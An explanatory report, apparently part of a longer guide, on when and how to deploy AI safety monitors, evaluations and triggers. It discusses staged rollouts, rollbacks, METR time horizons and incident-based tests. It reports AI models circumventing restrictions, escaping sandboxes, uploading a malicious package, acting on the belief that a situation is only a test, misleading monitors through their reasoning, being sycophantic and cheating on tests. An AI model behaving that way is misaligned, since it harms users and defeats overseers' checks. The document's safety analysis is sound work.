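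The 150 attacks that both monitors catch and the 15 that both miss don't help determine which monitor is better, so the comparison depends on the other 35, where one monitor catches 25 and the other catches 10. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. A 5 to 2 split has the same proportions but would be quite likely by chance.

In a shadow deployment, the developer can count the harmful exchanges that only the candidate catches without knowing how many there are in total. Staff read only the exchanges that the candidate flagged and the incumbent did not. Suppose that, of the 100 harmful exchanges among the ten million from before, the incumbent catches 80 and the candidate catches 90, including 12 of the 20 that the incumbent missed. The share prevented in the formula for the cost of waiting is then 12 out of 20, or 60%, rather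 than 90%.

Staff also have to read more flags for each harmful exchange they find. The candidate raised 90 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so staff read roughly 57 flags per harmful exchange. If the incumbent would have raised none of those false flags, staff read about 418 for each harmful exchange they would otherwise have missed. A developer willing to have staff read 57 flags per harmful exchange, but not 418, should either reject the candidate or make it stricter about what it flags.

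### When to stop testing

More testing gives a developer better information, and often a better candidate too, but users wait longer for it. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for a company that already uses a predictive model and then gains access to new data. A new model (the challenger) could use these data, but the company has few examples to train it on at first. At each check, the company retrains the challenger on everything collected so far. It then switches to the challenger, discards it for good, or keeps collecting data.

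Waiting improves the challenger but leaves less time to benefit from it. If the data cost the same before and after the switch, the company should continue for another period as long as:

**improvement from one more period × periods left afterwards > gain from using the challenger this period**

Suppose a hypothetical monitor has 12 months of useful life left and, if deployed now, would prevent $100,000 of harm a month, net of running costs. Another month of work would raise this to $115,000. The extra $15,000 a month over the remaining 11 months is worth $165,000, more than the $100,000 lost by waiting, so the developer should keep working on it. If a second month of work would add only $6,000 a month, the gain over the remaining ten months would be $60,000, less than the $115,000 lost by waiting, so the developer should deploy the monitor after the first month.

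In the basic model, the cost of the data and of switching determines whether the challenger is worth adopting, and the speed of its improvement determines when. Companies rarely know that speed beforehand. Digalakis and colleagues prove that a company can still do nearly as well as one with perfect foresight if it makes a reliable choice at roughly the right time. A company that will use the model for longer should collect data for longer before choosing, but not proportionally longer. Under their general rule, a period of use eight times as long justifies collecting data for about four times as long.

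One study tested three ways of deciding on 705,302 loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. The incumbent model was trained to predict defaults on 189,250 loans, using seven facts about each borrower and loan. The challenger could use 29. It was checked up to eight times, with about twice as many loans each time, from 500 at the first check to 127,500 at the last. The researchers repeated this on 30 samples of the data and compared the results with those of an "oracle" that had advance knowledge of how each choice would turn out.

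The impatient rule was based only on the challenger's current performance. It switched if the challenger was clearly worth adopting and stopped if it clearly was not. During the first three checks, when the challenger had seen at most 3,500 loans, the estimates were very noisy and often negative, so the rule sometimes discarded a challenger that would have become profitable. Requiring more certainty reduced these mistakes, but the rule often switched late, at a time that depended largely on chance.

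A single check at a fixed date worked well only if the date happened to be right. The fourth check, at 7,500 loans, was about the best time to switch for a simple model that learned quickly and was expensive to retrain. For a more complex model that learned slowly and was cheap to retrain, the best time was about the sixth check, at 31,500 loans.

The most reliable rule used the last two checks to estimate how fast the challenger was improving, added an allowance for noise, and projected the improvement forward. It stopped only when switching or discarding immediately was worth at least as much as any of these optimistic projections. Its results stayed close to the oracle's for both models. The optimism keeps a company from discarding a good challenger because of noisy early results and losing everything it could have gained. Continuing for too long can also cause losses. Switching one or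 two checks late caused a substantial loss for the model that was expensive to retrain, but a short delay caused only a small loss for the other model.

The same reasoning applies to a safety technique that improves during testing, such as a probe that engineers retrain on its own false positives. It applies less well to a finished monitor, because developers learn more about the monitor from further testing but don't improve it. The calculation for a pilot is a better guide for finished monitors.

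Safety techniques also produce much less feedback than loans. About 21% of the loans ended in default, so even the first 500 contained roughly 100 defaults. If 1 exchange in 100,000 were harmful, a developer would need about ten million exchanges to get 100 harmful ones, and would still have to identify them. The early noise that made the impatient rule go wrong could therefore last for most of a monitor's useful life. Simulated attacks shorten the wait, but the developer's conclusions then depend on which attacks are simulated.

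The look-ahead rule extrapolates from a recent trend, which attackers may disrupt. Borrowers do not usually study a lender's model in order to defeat it, but a safety monitor may improve steadily in testing and then get worse once people begin to probe it. Digalakis and colleagues also set the switching cost at zero in their main test. For a safety technique, switching may be the largest cost, and a developer needs stronger evidence before switching when that cost is high. A developer that counts only its own gains, as the companies in their model do, may also discard a technique that would be worth adopting once the harm to outsiders is included.

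Digalakis and colleagues recommend that a company set three things in its policy: how often it will check the challenger, how certain it must be before it switches or discards, and how much future improvement it may assume. A safety team should settle these before it sees any results. If it checks at the usual 95% standard every week and stops at the first favourable result, its chance of approving a useless technique will be well above 5%. The researchers avoid this in their proofs by requiring more certainty when there are more checks. Doubling the sample between checks also helps, because it then takes only eight checks to go from 500 cases to more than 60,000.

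## Introducing a technique in stages and keeping a way back

A safeguard that has passed its tests may still fail in service. The damage then depends on how many people the fault reaches and how long the developer takes to remove it. A staged rollout keeps the number of people small by extending a change to larger shares of use one step at a time. A rollback removes the fault by returning the system to its previous version. The procedure is short:

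1. Name one person who owns the rollout and can stop it.
2. Change one thing at a time.
3. Start with a small share of use, normally the company's own staff and then a few outside users.
4. Keep the incumbent running alongside the candidate.
5. Before starting, set numerical conditions for expanding the rollout and for reversing it.
6. Rehearse the reversal.

Most of these steps also appear in *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance for ordinary software companies from the American agencies CISA and the FBI and Australia's ACSC.

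### One owner, one change at a time

If nobody is responsible for fixing a known fault, it can persist because everyone assumes someone else is dealing with it. Redwood Research suspects this is why Anthropic repeatedly trained models on their own written reasoning. It guesses that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for keeping the error out of all of them. CISA, FBI and ACSC want a business leader to own the rollout process, and senior leaders to approve its written procedures at least once a year. Seniority matters because an engineer who notices a fault may not have the authority to stop a rollout and risk delaying a product.

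Changes released together can interfere with each other, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

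A developer who has approved one change and wants to add another should test the second on a model that already has the first. OpenAI did test the combined model, but its evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. Users liked the new version in a small live test. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A longer live test would probably not have helped, because it would still have measured users' approval, which flattery tends to raise.

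OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the live test looks good.

Changes can also interfere with each other when a developer makes them separately but too close together. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code complained that it had got worse. The three causes were a change to how much the model reasoned by default, a caching fault that appeared only in stale sessions, and an instruction to write shorter answers. Each affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of the tool.

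InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public. Internal use is a poor first stage unless staff use the version customers will get. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, broader tests eventually showed that the instruction to write less had lowered quality by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it after four days. The company now plans to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to the tool's standing instructions on each model, and to gradually release changes that might affect the model's intelligence, with a period of observation.

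### Starting with a small share

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells security software to companies, sent its customers' Windows machines new rules for detecting attacks, and the machines crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes, according to the times in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. This protected machines that had not yet loaded the file but did not repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

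The new rules could refer to 21 pieces of data, but the software on each machine supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed. In the tests, and in the four batches of rules CrowdStrike had already released, the 21st entry was a wildcard that matched anything, so the software never tried to read the missing data. One of the July rules required a specific value there. The software tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the rule because it, too, was written for 21 pieces of data.

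A staged rollout deals well with this kind of fault, because the machines crashed almost as soon as they received the rules. If CrowdStrike had sent them to 1% of the affected machines and watched for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing new rules in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, and it collects data from each group before moving on. Customers can choose where and when they receive updates. CrowdStrike also corrected the mismatch, added a check that stops its software reading past the end of the data, extended its tests to every field, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process.

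Failures in AI safeguards are often hard to see, so the developer has to decide how much evidence each stage needs. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, and a new monitor had a false-flag rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment. The live rate may be higher because users may retry blocked requests. The developer decides to roll back if the live rate reaches 0.1%, double the shadow rate.

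On 1% of traffic, the monitor would raise about 5 false flags a day at the original rate and 10 at the doubled rate. One day's count is too small to tell these rates apart. If the developer rolled back at eight or more, it would remove a sound monitor 13% of the time and keep a bad one 22% of the time. After a week the expected counts are 35 and 70, and with a limit of 50 the developer would decide wrongly less than 1% of the time in either case. The developer should set the length of the stage and the limit together. It can also add an automatic stop for severe faults, for example at 20 false flags in one day, which a sound monitor would reach less than once in a million days.

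During this stage the incumbent should keep running on all traffic, including the 1% that also has the candidate. If the candidate fails, users in the 1% still have the protection they had before. The other 99% serve as a comparison. If complaints rise by the same amount in both groups, the candidate is probably not the cause. Removing the incumbent is a separate change that needs its own stages.

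Staging leaves people with less protection until the rollout is complete. A week at 1% followed by three days at 10% gives up the equivalent of 9.6 days of full protection. In the earlier worked case, a working monitor brought a net benefit of $0.4 million a month, so this delay would cost about $130,000. After the incident that raised the benefit to $1.4 million a month, the same delay would cost about $450,000.

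CISA, FBI and ACSC therefore advise companies to consider a different rollout speed for urgent security fixes. The developer could start with 10% of exchanges and expand after a day, which would reduce the cost to about $42,000. It would see 100,000 exchanges in that day, compared with 70,000 in a week at 1%, so it would learn at least as much about false flags. But it would have less time to notice slower effects, such as users learning to get round the monitor.

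### Rehearsing the way back

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

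A developer should prepare a quick remedy that limits the damage and a slower one that removes the cause. For a monitor, the quick remedy may be to have it record its verdicts without blocking anything. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC recommend regular practice on simulated incidents and a written plan that includes checks that the rollback has worked.

A team can rehearse a rollback while the candidate handles its first 1% of traffic. The team switches the candidate off without warning and measures how long the incumbent takes to handle every request alone. They may find that the incumbent no longer works by itself, perhaps because somebody has reused its servers or changed the format of its input. The measurement also gives them a realistic rollback time for estimating how many people a fault would affect. If a fault affects 100 people an hour and staff notice it after two hours, a 24-hour rollback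 would leave 2,600 people affected, compared with 300 for a one-hour rollback.

### When to tie a change to a model release

The release of a new model is a convenient time to change its safeguards, because users already expect changes and the team has to repeat much of its testing anyway. New rewards and probes have to be introduced with a new model, because both are tied to a particular model.

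If a safeguard can run on the current model, developers should usually install it before they release a new model. If a developer introduces a new monitor and a new model on the same day and refusals double, it can't easily tell which one caused the increase. If it had installed the monitor two weeks earlier, it would know how often the monitor blocks requests to the old model, and it could attribute most of the later increase to the new model. Users of the old model would also have had two more weeks of protection.

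If a new model would be too dangerous without a new safeguard, the developer should delay the model's release until the safeguard is ready and have a rollback plan that covers both. If the developer then removes the safeguard and the previous one can't protect the new model, it has to withdraw the model too.

Changes that are released separately need their own checks. CrowdStrike tested its main software releases at length but sent detection rules separately so that they could reach customers quickly. A faulty set of rules therefore skipped the full release tests, and Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March. A team that can change a monitor's threshold outside its normal release process could make the same mistake.

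### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI introduced in stages the model described earlier, which was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. But the company added many of the safeguards only after the model had misbehaved.

During limited use inside the company, staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying to get around it. In some cases each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved, which a control that checks one action at a time can't detect.

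OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. When it improved the model's results on these, the model also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI then built a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can review what happened and resume the work if the alarm was false.

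Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI published no counts, and the test favoured the safeguards because OpenAI had designed them with these failures in mind. The model also doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so an uneventful session may only mean that it did nothing wrong that time.

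OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but a few weeks of limited use would not reveal a rare failure.

The first version of the safeguards was "deliberately conservative", and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. Starting strict gives a developer more data to learn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor scores each session from 0 to 100 and pauses those above 50. In a month it pauses 200 sessions, and staff find 10 real problems, all with scores above 70. Of the 190 false alarms, 120 scored below 70. Raising the threshold to 70 would remove those 120 interruptions and still catch all 10 known problems. If the threshold had started at 70, staff would have reviewed only the 80 sessions above it and would not know whether they were missing problems below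 it.

But ten problems is a small sample, so the team could be 95% confident only that the higher threshold would miss at most about a quarter of the problems the strict one catches. The team should therefore raise the threshold in steps and have staff keep reading a sample of the sessions that are no longer paused.

### Inoculation prompting

A change to training is harder to introduce in stages, because everyone who uses the finished model gets it. One example that takes little extra work is inoculation prompting, which is meant to stop a model from picking up bad habits from flawed training data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that passes only the given test. They hypothesise that the model then learns to cheat when asked, rather than in general. The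 developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

This technique is easy to try because only the wording of the training prompts changes, whereas repairing a flawed reward can be difficult or impossible. Wichers and colleagues tested it on small models in four settings. In one, they trained a model entirely on solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model still solved more problems correctly than before training. But the technique can be sensitive to wording. On a mathematics task, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made an instruction much less effective. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, also reports that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

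That study came out in October 2025. In November, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed that the company was using inoculation prompting in production training. Anthropic had been using the technique since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It released Opus 4 in May, so it adopted the technique months before the study appeared. Anthropic has not disclosed how long it tested the technique first. It applies inoculation prompting to "a significant subset" of its coding environments, including those where models are most likely to cheat, which limits the change to the places where it should do the most good.

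Almost a year after Opus 4, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reported a side effect of inoculation prompting. Models trained on bad examples with inoculation prompts behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, though still present, when the models learned from answers they had written themselves or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's production training is probably closer to these milder cases. Dubiński and colleagues used simpler training than reinforcement learning, and they think inoculation prompting may still be beneficial if developers know its limits.

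Standard tests can miss such a problem almost completely. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful answers. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for the answer in the form of code.

A developer using inoculation prompting should also test the model on prompts that resemble its training prompts. Choosing them by similar wording may not be enough. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the suppressed behaviour returned most often when a prompt put the model into an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning. The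 evidence is only correlational and comes from two sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5.

If Anthropic found this problem in a released model, it could not switch the technique off. It would have to retrain the model, return to an older one or add a monitor. Inoculation prompting took little effort to apply, which was a good reason to try it early, but that doesn't mean it is easy to undo.

### Signs that the timing was wrong

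Once a safeguard is in service, the way people treat it can show whether it came too early. Signs that a developer has waited too long usually appear somewhere else, in incidents and near misses. Each sign also has other possible explanations:

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Users override most of its warnings | Too early | Users have stopped reading the warnings |
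| Reviewers dismiss most of its alerts | Too early | Reviewers are overloaded or mistaken |
| Staff move their work to systems without it | Too early | Staff want to avoid being monitored |
| An incident occurs that a shelved technique would have caught | Too late | The technique would also have blocked a great deal of honest work |
| Staff catch serious problems by luck | Too late | Staff have become better at reporting problems |
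| An incident occurs in the one area that a working safeguard doesn't cover | Too late to extend it | The safeguard doesn't suit that area |

A developer shouldn't assume that a dismissed alert was false. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct alerts about training environments, and a manager who saw only the dismissals might have concluded that the monitors were not ready. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert, and it expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise.

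A developer can check whether reviewers are dismissing correct alerts by giving a random sample of the dismissed ones to new reviewers who don't see the original verdicts. Suppose reviewers upheld 20 of 400 alerts, so that only 5% seemed to be correct. If the new reviewers read 60 of the 380 dismissed alerts and find that 9 were correct, about 57 of the 380 probably were. About 19% of the monitor's alerts would then be correct. Users' overrides need the same check, particularly when a hurried user can dismiss a warning with one click.

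OpenAI and Anthropic have both had incidents in areas where they were already doing relevant work. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update, it had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release process. Anthropic's incidents of July 2026 happened during evaluations that outside companies hosted. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents, and it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

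After an incident, a developer can run a shelved technique on the incident's records and on ordinary traffic from the same week, rather than assume it would have prevented the incident. If the technique catches the incident but also flags thousands of harmless sessions, shelving it may have been right. A company that shelves many techniques will eventually have an incident that one of them would have caught, even if it judged every technique well. CISA, FBI and ACSC recommend studying near misses as well as incidents, which would give the developer more cases to judge by before anyone is harmed.

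## Replacing an evaluation that release decisions depend on

An evaluation protects people only through the decisions that depend on it. Suppose a company applies stronger safeguards to any model that solves more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If the company switches to harder tasks, a dangerous model may score below 50% without being any safer, and nobody can compare its new score with earlier models' scores.

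A change in the testing software can have the same effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

Keeping an outdated evaluation can be worse than replacing it, because people still trust it. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first was trained on early versions of tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the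 gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

In the worst of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave out the boundary tasks. In a later experiment, it trained a copy on more of them and measured "biased reasoning", the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the chosen version about 4.1. Anthropic did not have this measure when it made the choice.

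### Running the old and new evaluations together

A developer can avoid a sudden break by running both evaluations on the same models for a period. The models should include every new model and several older ones, with some on each side of the threshold. The team then estimates how the two sets of scores correspond, restates the threshold on the new scale and publishes both scores for each model. It retires the old evaluation on a date fixed in advance, but keeps a working copy in case someone questions the comparison.

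Suppose the company with the 50% threshold writes a harder set of hacking tasks and tests four existing models on both sets, with these invented results:

| Model | Old tasks solved | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8% |
| B | 35% | 17% |
| C | 45% | 24% |
| D | 60% | 36% |

On the old tasks, the 50% threshold is a third of the way from model C's score to model D's. The same point between their new scores is 28%, so that becomes the new threshold. If the company had kept the threshold at 50%, model D would no longer have needed the stronger safeguards.

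The company then tests a fifth model, which solves 48% of the old tasks, below the old threshold, and 31% of the new ones, above the new threshold. If the new set has 200 tasks, a score near 28% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the disagreement may be due to chance. During the overlap, the company should apply the safeguards if either score is above its threshold, since it can remove them later if they prove unnecessary.

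The company should also set the new threshold before it tests the fifth model. Otherwise, staff who want to release the model can pick whichever conversion allows it to pass.

The 28% figure is less exact than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If so, the company knows only that the new threshold lies between 24% and 36%. It could test more models in that range or choose 24% to be cautious.

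Converting a threshold makes sense when the old evaluation measured the right thing but has become too easy. If the developer is replacing an evaluation because it missed a danger, a converted threshold would preserve the mistake. The developer then has to set a new threshold by deciding how much of the behaviour it will accept.

### How METR changed its time-horizon measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has changed a widely followed evaluation several times while people were relying on it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

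**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 21 hours. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the statement released with the estimate, METR said it did not believe the upper end of that range but had too few long tasks to rule it out. Only 14 of the 170 tasks took a person eight hours or more.

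METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger suite in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. This brought the total to 228, of which 31 took eight hours or more, although METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 320 minutes, and the top of its range fell to about 12 hours. METR published old and new scores side by side:

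| Model | Original suite (minutes) | January 2026 suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single multiplier converts one column into the other. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first six models' scores predicts about 530 minutes for Opus 4.5, far above the 320 that METR measured. A developer who extrapolated from weaker models to convert a threshold near five hours would have set the new one much too high.

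Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal gains either. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR had also moved to new testing software and checked its effect separately. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. The new software therefore doesn't explain the rise to 320, which came from the new tasks or from chance.

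METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. It had run two models on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them. A company planning an overlap should start while it can still run its older models.

The new suite made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong forum post, called the faster progress the most relevant news in the update, but METR's explanation was that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Readers could check this because both sets of scores were public.

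### A correction that moved scores without a new test

In March, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting software, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat and inflated the strongest models' horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 14.5 hours in February, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, and 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. A company with a 13-hour limit would have found the model above the limit in February and below it in March.

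Other reasonable choices change the estimate even more. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removes a handful of tasks on which it did very well. METR also tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but cut its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. A company that uses such a measure to decide on releases needs a wide margin below the level it considers dangerous.

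METR handled the reporting well. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lets readers switch between the two suites, download the data and see a dated log that includes the correction.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the January suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

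METR published a newer version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

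Some of the new tasks test judgement. For example, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The older suites had no comparable tasks, so a developer who wanted a threshold for judgement would have to set it from scratch.

### When a test built from an incident can block a release

Anthropic's pre-release audits missed the misbehaviour behind the July incidents, and the company says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since made three scenarios a standard part of pre-release testing. One is based on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved:

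| Scenario | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempted escape from a sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model that caused an incident ought to fail a test based on it, and Mythos 5 clearly fails the hacking exercise. The zeros in the bottom row would mean little by themselves, because a broken test would produce them too. But Anthropic also ran a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flawed rewards, and this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the test can detect at least one badly behaved model.

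A developer can use such a test to block a model that behaves about as badly as the one in the incident long before the test can support finer distinctions. With 150 runs per model, the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each have a margin of error of about 7 points, so a limit of 32% would pass one and block the other by chance.

The percentages also can't be used to forecast how often a model will misbehave in real use, because an automated auditor actively tries to provoke misbehaviour in these tests, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise outside them. At first, then, any severe failure should hold up the release until someone has read the transcripts and explained the failure. The developer can add a numerical limit after running the test on several models and on variations of the incident.

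A developer should keep some variations of an evaluation's scenarios out of training, so that it can tell whether any improvement carries over to new situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on a test informed by the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement in one kind of situation, and OpenAI would need to test other kinds to find out how far it extends.

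### When models recognise the test

A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, but Anthropic's results suggest that it may also behave worse. In the hacking exercise, the models did severe harm only in runs where they thought at least part of the situation was fake. They were right, and they may have been able to tell because a language model had written the messages that supposedly came from people.

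In the real incident, Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations.

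As models get better at recognising tests, the rate of harm measured by an old evaluation can rise or fall even if nothing else about the models changes. If a model recognises 60% of test runs and does harm only in half of those, the measured rate is 30%. If its successor recognises 90% and is otherwise identical, the rate rises to 45%. But if both models do harm only in half of the runs they think are real, the rate falls from 20% to 5%, and the developer may believe that its training has worked.

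A developer should record how often each model identifies the evaluation as a test, and report the rate of harm separately for those runs. A sharp rise in recognition is a reason to start building a replacement. The record will be incomplete, because a model's output doesn't always show that it has recognized the test. Comparing the recognition rate with how often models label real traffic a test, as OpenAI did for its replayed conversations, shows whether the evaluation is unusually easy to spot.

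Old tests can also leak into training. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and that their topics were public. A company could raise its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally. Keeping some tasks private and scoring them separately, as METR did for Opus 4.6, makes such training easier to detect.

The grader can also be misled. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who uses a language model to grade a test should have it grade some runs from the actions alone.

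## Adopting safeguards after an incident or a capability threshold

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges a developer to adopt a safeguard or pause. Without one, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a new model has to judge its own safeguards after it has paid for training and while customers are waiting, when it badly wants them to be good enough. The developer sets the trigger before anyone knows which model will meet it or what a delay will cost, so staff have less reason to bend it. They also know which safeguards they will need and can start building them.

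### Writing a trigger that outsiders can check

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing a "High" model, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. A "Critical" model could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, so it also requires safeguards during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

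OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes clear when each obligation starts, but whether OpenAI has met it is much harder to judge because the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership, which would have to explain a delay to customers, can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

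A trigger is easier to check if it leaves little to judgement, as in these invented examples:

| Part of the trigger | Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The model is dangerously good at hacking | The model solves at least 50% of a private set of hacking tasks |
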